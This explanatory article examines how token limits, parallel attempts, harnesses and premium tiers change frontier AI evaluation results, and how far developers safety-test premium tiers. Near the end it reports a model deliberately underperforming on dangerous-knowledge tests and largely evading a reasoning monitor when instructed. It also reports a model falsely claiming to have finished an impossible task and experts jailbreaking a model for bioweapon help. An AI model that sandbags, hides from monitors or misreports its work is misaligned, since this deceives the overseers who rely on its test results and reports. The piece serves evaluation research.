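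A tight token limit underestimates models most on long tasks, where they run out of tokens before they can finish. One of UK AISI's simulated networks, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could do it.

Newer models also gain more from a large token budget, so a fixed limit makes progress look slower than it is. UK AISI found that the growth trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so their scores are lower bounds.

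One caveat is that the models found out whether each answer they submitted was right. This is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked. The gains also vary by subject. On HealthBench, a medical test, all the models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Results on questions about laboratory work may look more like those on HealthBench than those on hacking, since a model in a chat window can't run the experiment to check its answer.

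### One long attempt or ten short ones

A larger token budget is different from a premium tier that runs attempts in parallel. McFadyen and colleagues compared these two uses of computation by giving the same total budget to either one long attempt or ten shorter ones, where a single success among the ten was enough. They included other tasks that involve tools in this comparison, but not the cybersecurity tasks.

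| Test | Type of task | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics with code | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Splitting the token budget into several short attempts helped a lot with questions that a model answers from knowledge and reasoning, but much less with long tasks, where every short attempt may run out of tokens partway through. The benefit was also smaller for newer models. On the study's 12 FrontierMath problems, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

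These figures assume that something picks out the successful attempt, which a real premium tier may fail to do. They suggest that parallel computation is more likely to raise scores on biology questions than on long hacking tasks. For hacking, a tester who gives a standard API model enough tokens may approach or even exceed a premium tier's performance. Nobody has published a head-to-head test large enough to confirm this.

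Repeated attempts still help an attacker who can afford them. OpenAI reported that in UK AISI's tests before GPT-5.5's release, the model solved 66.7% of expert-level tasks in one attempt and 90.5% within five, with wide margins of error of 16 and 13 points. GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, and in three of ten in results that UK AISI published in May.

More computation may help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used finished runs to calculate what each would have achieved if it had stopped at a smaller budget. Success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with spending, though the gains varied widely between models. On a test of investigating attacks, higher spending did not meaningfully improve scores, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored best at a lower cost than several rivals. One benchmark on each side is weak evidence for a general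 rule. A plausible reason is that extra attempts give an attacker new chances to recover from a mistake, while an investigator who has misread the evidence gets no sign of the error.

### Stronger models and saturated tests

By the spring of 2026, UK AISI had to limit the number of tokens models could use in its cyber tests, because without a limit they succeeded too often for it to estimate the length of task at which they would start to fail. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI keeps the limit at 2.5 million tokens partly so that results stay comparable over time. Even with that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so on all six. A premium version of either model could hardly have scored higher on those tests.

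The same thing has since happened with a much harder test. UK AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had been through a security review and had no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. This does not prove perfect reliability, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would manage 12 in a row about once in 20 tries, but it leaves little room for a premium tier to score higher. The standard versions of the strongest models of late 2026 already pass many of the tests on which a premium tier might once have shown an advantage.

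### What users get after refusals and filters

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results therefore do not show how the model performs in public use. The biology finding for Deep Think has a similar limitation, because Google tested the model before adding its new safeguards. Such tests measure capability, meaning what a model can do without restrictions. A subscriber gets that capability only to the extent that the model complies with requests and the filters let its answers through.

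The biosecurity group SecureBio tested the launched version of GPT-5 and a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained to comply with nearly every request. On tasks that required several steps of laboratory planning, the helpful-only version substantially outperformed experienced people, but the launched version refused every prompt. A tester who had only the launched version and counted refusals as failures would have given a highly capable model a score of zero.

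Refusals are much rarer on multiple-choice questions, and the launched version sometimes scored higher on them than the helpful-only version. OpenAI reported that the launched version scored 41.4% on a virology test, against 37.7% for the helpful-only version, and 53.7% against 42.9% on a test about human pathogens. Removing a model's safety training can evidently reduce its accuracy, so a helpful-only score is not always the model's highest possible score.

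Safeguards can also fail. Before launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI had experts try to trick it into helping with biological weapons, and with sustained effort they sometimes got it to answer. A separate system that checks conversations caught the serious cases, and in the launch version it blocked all the ones the experts had found. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 refused more strongly than earlier OpenAI models, but did not systematically test how well those refusals would hold up against a determined user.

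Deep Think's daily prompt limit, which hinders outside testers, also counts as a safeguard. Google DeepMind argues that preparing a weapon would take many interactions over a long period, giving its monitoring more chances to detect it. The limit slows such a user down. Deep Think also refused more requests than Gemini 2.5 Pro, including some harmless ones, so the premium tier could be less useful than the standard model to a subscriber with a borderline question.

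How much a model helps can also depend on the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, while members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme face fewer restrictions. Two people who pay for the same premium tier may therefore get different levels of help with the same hacking task, and the score in a safety report may not reflect what either of them gets.

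## How much does an agent product add to the model inside it?

The harness around a model can add almost nothing to its score or tens of points, depending on the task. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, with a minimal harness and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. But on software tasks, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, found no clear advantage for Codex or Claude Code over its own general-purpose harnesses. Some agent products also use newer or specially trained weights, which in Deep Research probably mattered more than the web browsing.

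### One session of Deep Research and one of Codex

Suppose a ChatGPT subscriber asks Deep Research how heat pump subsidies differ across Europe. After the clarifying questions, the research model makes a plan and issues a search. The harness runs the search and returns the results, the model picks a page, and the harness returns the page's text. If the model reads that one country has ended its scheme, it can stop researching that scheme and look for a replacement. To convert currencies or draw a chart, the model writes a short Python program, which the harness runs.

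The model's notes are everything it has read and worked out so far. It checks them mostly by looking for a second source or noticing that two pages disagree. It stops searching when it judges that it has enough material, or when it reaches a limit on time or tool use, and then writes a report with links. OpenAI trained it on browsing tasks to make these decisions itself, so the surrounding software can be fairly simple.

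The command-line version of Codex starts a session by combining OpenAI's instructions, a list of tools, any guidance the project's owners have written for agents, and the user's message into a request to the model. The model replies with a command, such as a search of the code for a function's name. Codex runs the command, usually in a sandbox that restricts file changes and internet access, then adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model for the next step.

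On long jobs the model keeps a to-do list. It can run the project's tests after an edit and try again if one fails. The session ends when the model replies with a message to the user instead of a command. Nothing in this loop independently checks that the job is finished, so if the model stops early, the session ends with the job incomplete.

A model can take in only so much text at once, and a long session eventually exceeds the limit. Codex then uses "compaction", which replaces the conversation so far with a condensed version. Codex also keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier steps so the model doesn't have to redo it. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), ChatGPT uses both features too, and API customers can switch them on.

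### What outsiders can copy

Codex's command-line program is open source, so outside testers can copy most of Codex and run another company's model in it. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) put a compressed version of the Chinese open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next into the Codex software and ran it without internet access. The system scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices, and some of the submissions used weights with extra training, so the scores can't be used to measure how much Codex itself contributed.

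Deep Research is harder to reproduce. Its API version comes with web search and a tool for running code, and developers can cap the number of tool calls. They don't get the instructions that guide the models inside ChatGPT, or the information the app has saved about a user.

OpenAI keeps the contents of retained reasoning and compaction unreadable, so a tester who turns on these features still can't see what the agent remembered when it went wrong.

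### Where Deep Research's gains came from

At launch, Deep Research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI compared this with 9.1% for o1 and 13.0% for o3-mini, neither of which could browse. Deep Research also ran on a version of o3, a stronger model, so web access alone may not explain why it scored twice as high as o3-mini. The scores OpenAI published with o3 two months later allow a fairer comparison.

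| Configuration | Web search and Python | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | No | 9.1% |
| o3-mini, high effort | No | 13.0% |
| o3 | No | 20.3% |
| o3 | Yes | 24.9% |
| Deep Research | Yes | 26.6% |

Deep Research scored 13.6 points above o3-mini. Switching from o3-mini to o3 accounts for 7.3 of those points, and adding tools accounts for another 4.6. That leaves 1.7 points for Deep Research's special training, harness and longer running time combined, which is small enough to be chance. The split is rough because the o3 that OpenAI released differed from the version inside Deep Research, OpenAI had also trained the released o3 to use tools, and o3-mini answered only the questions without images.

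Special training mattered far more on BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. GPT-4o scored 0.6% without browsing and 1.9% with it, while Deep Research scored 51.5%. Browsing helped GPT-4o little because it stopped searching after a few queries. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, scored 9.9% without web access, higher than GPT-4o with browsing. OpenAI acknowledged that it had trained Deep Research on data meant to make it good at this kind of task.

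That advantage didn't last long. The standard o3 scored 49.7% on BrowseComp when OpenAI gave it browsing and Python, within two points of Deep Research. A tester who could call o3 in April 2025 and connected it to a search tool would have had most of Deep Research's ability on both tests, two months before Deep Research reached the API.

The effect of longer running time is harder to isolate, because a model that can't search well gains little from more searching. OpenAI reported at launch that Deep Research's success rate on expert tasks rose with the number of tool calls allowed. On GAIA, a test of multi-step questions for AI assistants, Deep Research scored 67.4% in a single run and 72.6% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 runs. The previous record was 63.6%, less than four points below the single-run score.

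The system card's evidence on browsing is similarly mixed. On a test of facts about people, Deep Research answered more than 80% of questions correctly, against roughly half for GPT-4o and o1, as expected of a system that can look people up. But the cybersecurity results behind its medium-risk rating came from runs without browsing. Given 12 attempts at each challenge, the model solved about two thirds of the professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, up from about a fifth for o3-mini, and most of that increase came from its weights.

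### The same model at 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 gives the clearest recent example of a harness changing a result while the weights stay the same. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of turn-based games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying actions. Scoring compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a human baseline, the median among people who completed that level. A model gets 100% only if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. A score of 70% can therefore mean that the model failed some levels, took more actions than the baseline on others, or both.

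ARC Prize uses two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features, which for OpenAI's models are retained reasoning and compaction. By default, ARC Prize gives models no web search or tool for running code. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from both harnesses for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only the Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude's higher score, presumably with the adapter, comes from ARC Prize's *Results*.

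| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | About 80% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads by about ten points with the Standard harness, and Gemini 4 Argon is far behind. With the adapter, all three models are within three points of each other. Each score comes from a single run, so the order of the models in the right-hand column means little. Most of Gemini's deficit with the Standard harness was in keeping track of what it had already learned, so the Standard scores alone would make it look much worse at learning new games than it is.

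OpenAI had examined the problem that July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's semi-private games. The harness used at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, and the model gradually lost the record of its early moves. With retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

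ARC Prize defended its approach at the time, telling The Decoder that its official scores avoid company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. In September it began reporting scores from both harnesses, saying that they measure different things. The Standard harness tests whether a model can manage with very little help, which ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to do. OpenAI holds that tests should match the conditions in which people use its models. Both aims are reasonable, but the Provider Adapter score is the relevant one for estimating the performance a Codex user can get.

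Even with the adapter, the model can't write and run programs during the game, which it can do in Codex. When ARC Prize gave the earlier GPT-6 Astra a sandbox in a third, more advanced harness, the model built its own tools for each game, including programs that read the board and searched for a good sequence of moves.

### When memory replaces thinking

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra at every reasoning effort in both harnesses and reported the scores and costs in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

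| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising GPT-6 Astra's effort from low to max added 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one with the adapter. More thinking at each turn seems to have partly made up for the thoughts that the Standard harness discarded and the adapter kept. Testers using different harnesses would have reached opposite conclusions about how much extra computation helps the model.

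The stronger setup was also cheaper at every effort level, though even the cheapest run cost well over the $10,000 cap in ARC Prize's testing policy. Premium tiers usually improve answers by using more computation, but here a better harness improved the result while using less. On the games that GPT-6 Astra solved in both setups, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

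The low scores came from a choice of test settings, not from anything OpenAI withheld, and none of this required access to a private product. Testers are most likely to miss this loss of reasoning in scripts that still use Chat Completions. OpenAI says it has seen other public tests that dropped the model's reasoning in this way.

Outsiders can also build a harness that beats the company's own settings. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened, and plan its moves inside the program. The model scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. When a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher effort level and kept the better result, which inflates the score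 somewhat but can't explain a gain of that size.

A harness that works very well on familiar tasks may fail on new ones. The Decoder reported that in a test with Duke University, a hand-crafted harness took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game its builders knew, but the model scored 0% on a game they didn't know. Anyone can study the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so the results of Zeng and colleagues are weaker evidence about new tasks than ARC Prize's adapter scores, which come from games it does not publish.

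### METR's comparison with Codex and Claude Code

METR measures agents by their "time horizon". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. METR bases its estimates on more than a hundred software tasks, which it normally runs in its own harnesses. Critics therefore suspected that it was underestimating models whose makers had spent years improving products for this kind of work.

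METR (2026) tested this suspicion with two models on the same set of tasks. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a very simple loop in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a more elaborate harness. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals to select the best one. Because Triframe samples in parallel at every step, it is a demanding comparison for Codex, which runs a single loop.

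To judge whether any difference was real, METR used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the results and recalculates both horizons each time. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex, OpenAI's own product, came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%. If anything, GPT-5 did slightly worse in Codex, but by the usual standard the difference would be significant only if Codex had come out ahead in less than 2.5% of the samples.

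A result like this can rule out a very large advantage but not a moderate one. METR's estimates are imprecise even for a single agent. Its estimated horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. Giving both harnesses the same tasks removes some of that noise, but an improvement of 20% or 30% could still have gone undetected.

METR checked whether the test had been unfair to the products. Claude Code was still improving near the end of its 8-million-token budget, so METR repeated the run with 32 million, and the horizon barely changed. It also reviewed the tasks on which the products did much worse and corrected the scores where a stray space or line break had made a right answer count as wrong. But METR ran Codex with the standard GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the model trained for that product. METR thinks GPT-5-Codex might have done better but doubts that it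 would have doubled the horizon.

Some failures occurred because the products were designed for interactive use. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once completed a four-step plan, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that working through a to-do list may have made it less likely to start again. In normal use, a person would have stepped in at that point, so the test may underrate the products for interactive work while measuring unsupervised work fairly.

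METR's result and the ARC-AGI-3 result are compatible. In software tasks, most of the important information stays on the computer, in files and test results the agent can reread, while in an ARC-AGI-3 game the agent has to remember what it learned from earlier moves. So for software, a simple loop that lets the agent run commands and see their output probably provides most of what a product offers. A poor harness can still hurt performance, as Epoch AI's 11-point range for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified suggests. Both models METR tested date from 2025. Three earlier, less formal checks with other models also found no major improvement.

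### Ranking products instead of models

Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index scores each model inside a finished product. OpenAI's models run in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code and Meta's in Muse Code. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 67 at its release in September. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored about the same, and Claude Fable 5.1 led with 70.

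On the company's Intelligence Index, which ranks models across many general tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 61, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. In Codex, however, the new model scored two points higher than its predecessor and used a third as many tokens at max effort. Someone choosing a coding tool by the general index alone would have missed that improvement. GPT-6 Astra in Codex also cost less than half as much per task as Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, which had the same score.

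Readers can't tell from the index whether Claude Fable 5.1 led because of the model or because of Claude Code. To find out, a tester would have to run each model in each harness, as METR did on a small scale. Products also change between tests. OpenAI updated the Codex harness when it released GPT-6 Astra, and reported that the two changes together made Codex 1.9 times as fast on Mind2Web, a test of using websites. A person who upgraded would have noticed the speedup without knowing which change had caused it.

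Scores from different months may not be comparable either. GPT-6 Astra's score had fallen from 67 to 53 by November, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Artificial Analysis had probably changed the tests or the scale. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had just reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, also scored 53, so by this measure it was no better as a coding agent than its predecessor. Some users complained that it went in circles or stopped during long jobs to ask strange questions, problems that a single-number index may not capture.

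### Which tasks depend on the harness

The harness matters most when a task requires something that isn't in the model's weights, such as an answer that is on the web. In OpenAI's own results for Humanity's Last Exam, tools added 12.3 points to GPT-5.4's score and 10.8 to GPT-5.5's, while switching to the Pro version without tools added only 2.9 and 1.7. A tester with a limited budget would therefore learn more about how well these models can answer expert questions by connecting a search tool than by paying for Pro.

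Memory matters on long tasks that depend on discoveries made many steps earlier. ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, because the rules of each game are unfamiliar and the Standard harness keeps only the model's own notes. Breaking into a large computer network is somewhat similar, since a password or a dead end found in the first hour may matter in the tenth. Dropping the model's reasoning between steps would probably lower its score on such a test, but by less if the agent writes its findings to files.

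For programming tasks with tests that the agent can run, a simple harness with enough tokens usually performs almost as well as the commercial product. The product may be more useful to a programmer who watches the work and corrects it than to one who leaves it running overnight, but neither METR's horizons nor ARC-AGI-3 measures that difference. A harness can do little for a question that needs no outside facts, so the gains have to come from the model or from extra computation on each answer.

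## Do developers test the premium tiers themselves?

Developers test some of them. Of the eight premium tiers and agent products in the table below, developers published separate results on dangerous capabilities for four, at launch or within weeks. For the other four, OpenAI and Google relied on the standard model's results or published nothing specific at launch. OpenAI usually justifies relying on the standard model's results by saying that the premium tier runs the same weights, so the results apply to both. This proxy claim is fairly sound for hacking tests that already allow many attempts. It is weaker for biology tests that allow only one attempt, and for tests of how a model behaves.

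### The published record

| Configuration | Release | Safety results published for it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | 2 Feb 2025 | Its own system card, about three weeks later |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | None; OpenAI referred readers to o3's card |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 Aug 2025 | Its own model card |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Aug 2025 | Biology tests, in GPT-5's card |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | None that critics could find |
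| Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade | 12 Feb 2026 | None that critics could find at launch |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None that critics could find |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Four biology tests and one cybersecurity test, in GPT-5.5's card |

OpenAI published Deep Research's system card on the day it extended the product to the $20 plan. By then, subscribers to the $200 plan had been using it for 23 days with no public account of the tests behind its medium-risk rating in cybersecurity.

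When OpenAI released o3-pro that June, it wrote only that the product used the same underlying model as o3 and that o3's system card contained the full safety details. For GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI explicitly said that tests of the underlying model were a proxy for tests of Pro, except in biology, where it tested Pro as well.

OpenAI did not repeat that exception with GPT-5.4. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers the standard model and does not mention GPT-5.4 Pro, released the same day. OpenAI has revised the card twice since. In March it added an appendix on GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and weaker model, with scores on eight tests of biology, hacking and AI research. In April it updated the results on whether a monitor can follow the model's written reasoning. The card now includes capture-the-flag scores for the mini model (81%) and the standard model (88%), but none for Pro, the strongest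 of the three.

OpenAI again used GPT-5.5's results as a proxy for GPT-5.5 Pro's, but wrote that it tests Pro separately where the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture". It also explained why it skipped the capture-the-flag test. A day later, OpenAI (2026) added information on the safeguards for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the API.

Even in the exceptions, coverage is incomplete. The results for attacks on simulated networks cover only the standard model, and OpenAI gave no reason for leaving Pro out. Its discussion of the AI research tests doesn't mention Pro either. The sentence there that rules out a High rating refers to GPT-5.4 Thinking, a name apparently left over from the previous card.

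Google, by contrast, published a separate card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which reported the early warning on weapons-related knowledge, but released the February 2026 upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think without a card that critics could find. At that launch, outsiders also had no published results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard model with the same weights, because it came out a week later. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reportedly includes some hacking tests in Deep Think mode, and the results did not suggest that it was more capable than the standard mode.

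### What the critics objected to

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected when o3-pro came out without a system card. He argued that the term "system card" is meant to show that the model isn't the only thing that matters. In his view, if OpenAI had decided that a full assessment wasn't worth the time because the results would hardly differ, it should have written that down. He worried less about o3-pro itself than about lax habits, which become more dangerous as models improve.

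The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had a narrower complaint. He wanted o3-pro on the same charts as o3, because OpenAI's safety framework relies on test results and o3-pro's would presumably differ from o3's.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the jump in ability from Google's Deep Think upgrade was large enough to call for a card. He also pointed to an incentive against disclosure, since a company that publishes nothing may avoid the criticism it would attract by disclosing risks.

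Parv Mahajan and his colleague, who had run GPT-5.2 Pro by accident, turned to GPT-5.4 Pro after its release in March 2026. They argued that it was probably the best system in the world for several kinds of risky work, including biological research, and that OpenAI had released it with no public safety tests. They did not think it was likely to cause a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI's filters would still apply. They worried that researchers would get a false picture of current risks and would notice too late if Pro was much better at dual-use work.

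They also corrected their article, which had at first left open whether Pro was a separate model. After readers pointed them to OpenAI's statement about GPT-5 Pro, they accepted that Pro was probably a harness around the standard weights, and that others had raised the problem before them. They still recommended that a small outside team test such systems soon after release. OpenAI had made an exception for GPT-5 Pro, and nobody outside the company could check whether GPT-5.4 Pro deserved one too.

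GPT-5.5's card, published the following month, includes part of what Brundage and Mowshowitz had asked for: a stated rule, several Pro scores next to the standard ones, and a reason for one of the omissions.

### The proxy claim at its strongest

A premium tier that runs on the same weights as the standard model has the same knowledge but draws on it more reliably. Anyone with an API key can do something similar by asking the standard model the same question many times and having it choose the best answer, so a company that releases the standard model has in effect released a rough version of the premium tier too.

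A careful developer has to judge the standard model by what people could do with it in a good harness. If the model is safe enough under that assumption, the company's own harness adds no new danger. The premium version keeps the standard model's training to refuse harmful requests, and the company can put the same filters in front of both versions. The premium tier is also slower and more expensive, which makes it less attractive for large-scale misuse. Repeating every test would cost money, delay the release and provide little new information.

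This is a good argument, but tests of the standard model can stand in for Pro only if the developer pushed the model hard enough to show roughly the most that its weights can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card describes its results as a lower bound, which longer runs or "different forms of scaffolding" could exceed. Pro is a different form of scaffolding, so these results cannot by themselves rule out that Pro crosses a capability threshold.

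The comparison with a home-made harness is also imperfect. Outsiders can't see the model's reasoning, so their judge has to choose between finished answers, while a developer's judge can read the full reasoning. Outsiders can partly make up for this by asking for a summary of the reasoning with each answer, but OpenAI's own version is probably better.

The argument does not apply when the weights differ, as they did for Deep Research, the original Codex and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Each needed its own tests, and the table above lists two of the three, each with its own card.

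### How much computation the standard model got

The way OpenAI scores a test decides how well the standard model can stand in for Pro. The scoring rules in the GPT-5.4 card vary a good deal:

| Test | What counts as the standard model's result |
|---|---|
| Capture the flag | At least one success in 12 attempts |
| Attack on a simulated network | At least one success in 16 attempts |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | The consensus answer from 32 attempts |
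| Virology, ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench | One attempt |
| CVE-Bench (web applications) | Average of single attempts |

If Pro only picks one of 12 or fewer attempts, it cannot beat the standard model's pass@12 on a capture-the-flag challenge, so the proxy claim is almost mathematically certain. The tacit knowledge test already uses a vote over many attempts. The other biology tests and CVE-Bench give the standard model only one attempt, so they don't account for Pro's extra attempts.

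Even many attempts can understate what a model can do if each one is too short. In the tests described in GPT-5's card, gpt-5-thinking had 30 tries at each of five simulated networks and never succeeded without hints, while the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini broke into one of them twice. OpenAI said the likely reason was that the larger model typically worked for a shorter time. gpt-5-thinking also stood in for GPT-5 Pro in cybersecurity. Its result was plainly not the most that its weights could do, though extra parallel attempts might not have helped Pro much if each one also stopped early.

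Testing has become more demanding since then. For GPT-5, the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, allowed 50 turns per challenge. For GPT-5.4, it allowed up to 1,000 turns at the highest reasoning effort then available, and condensed the conversation every 100,000 tokens so the model could continue. A proxy claim based on such tests is much better supported.

Even tests with large token budgets have not found the limit of models' performance on long hacking tasks. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 was still improving at 100 million tokens per attempt in UK AISI's tests on simulated networks. Chemistry and biology questions take less time to answer, so a developer can get close to a model's best performance with far less computation. OpenAI has mostly tested Pro in those two fields.

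A model could also deliberately underperform on tests. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed. The same monitor caught nearly all of them with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that the company would probably be unable to catch such underperformance reliably. Because the model was following instructions, the experiment is evidence that it can underperform deliberately, but not that it does so unprompted. A model that underperformed in the standard tests would presumably do the same in tests of Pro. This possibility makes it less certain that anyone knows the standard model's full ability, but running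 more tests on the premium tier would not solve that problem.

### When a few points would change the decision

OpenAI's reason for testing GPT-5 Pro was that the standard model was near a threshold. By that rule, a Pro version needs its own tests only if a modest gain over the standard model could change the rating, and therefore the safeguards.

GPT-5.4 fell about one question short of one of the biology thresholds. It scored 35.75% on the 156-question TroubleshootingBench, against an expert score of 36.4%. When OpenAI counted refusals and similar answers as correct, the model's score rose to 38.85%, above the experts' score. GPT-5.4 Pro could easily have crossed the threshold without that adjustment.

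But that would not have changed the model's ratings or safeguards. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 as High in biology and cybersecurity and had applied the safeguards for both ratings. The next level up is "Critical", which in biology means helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and an extra point or two on a troubleshooting test is little evidence of that. So OpenAI had a reasonable case for leaving Pro out, but it did not make that case in the card, which was Brundage's complaint.

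The thresholds are also less solid than they look. In the appendix on GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not in fact reached the High level in biology. It relied on a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology procedures in a real laboratory. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the main workflow, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced the novices' chances, made no difference or helped considerably.

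GPT-5 became available only partway through the trial, and nobody compared it with GPT-5 Pro. But the uncertainty about how well written test scores predict performance in a laboratory was probably larger than the few points between the standard model and Pro.

The AI self-improvement rating now depends most on the proxy claim. GPT-6 Astra is already rated Critical in cybersecurity, the top of OpenAI's scale, so no premium tier can raise that rating. In AI self-improvement, it is still rated below High. In a test using 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, Astra found about 32 (78%), which OpenAI describes as below its indicative threshold. OpenAI does not state the threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether a premium tier that found three more bugs would reach it.

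The same question applies to OpenAI's machine learning test. OpenAI uses a harness with extra test-time compute to produce strong reference solutions, then ranks the model's results without that harness against them. The harness evidently gets better results from OpenAI's models on this kind of work, but the score in the card is for the model without it.

### Honesty and refusals

Most of the debate has been about ability, but a system card also reports whether a model refuses harmful requests and tells the truth about its work. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort and safety tests, such as those on disallowed content, at the lowest setting in use. It chose the low setting because that covers the vast majority of use, which is sensible, but the published refusal figures therefore come from the configuration least like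 a premium tier.

Choosing among several attempts could make a premium tier more or less truthful than the standard model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a programming task that was impossible to complete. According to OpenAI, the model falsely claimed to have finished it in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. If a premium tier made eight independent attempts at such a task, the chance of at least one false claim would be 1 − 0.71^8, or 94%. If the judge that picks the final answer prefers reports of success, the user will nearly always get a false one. If the judge checks the work properly, it will discard the false claims and return an honest report of failure.

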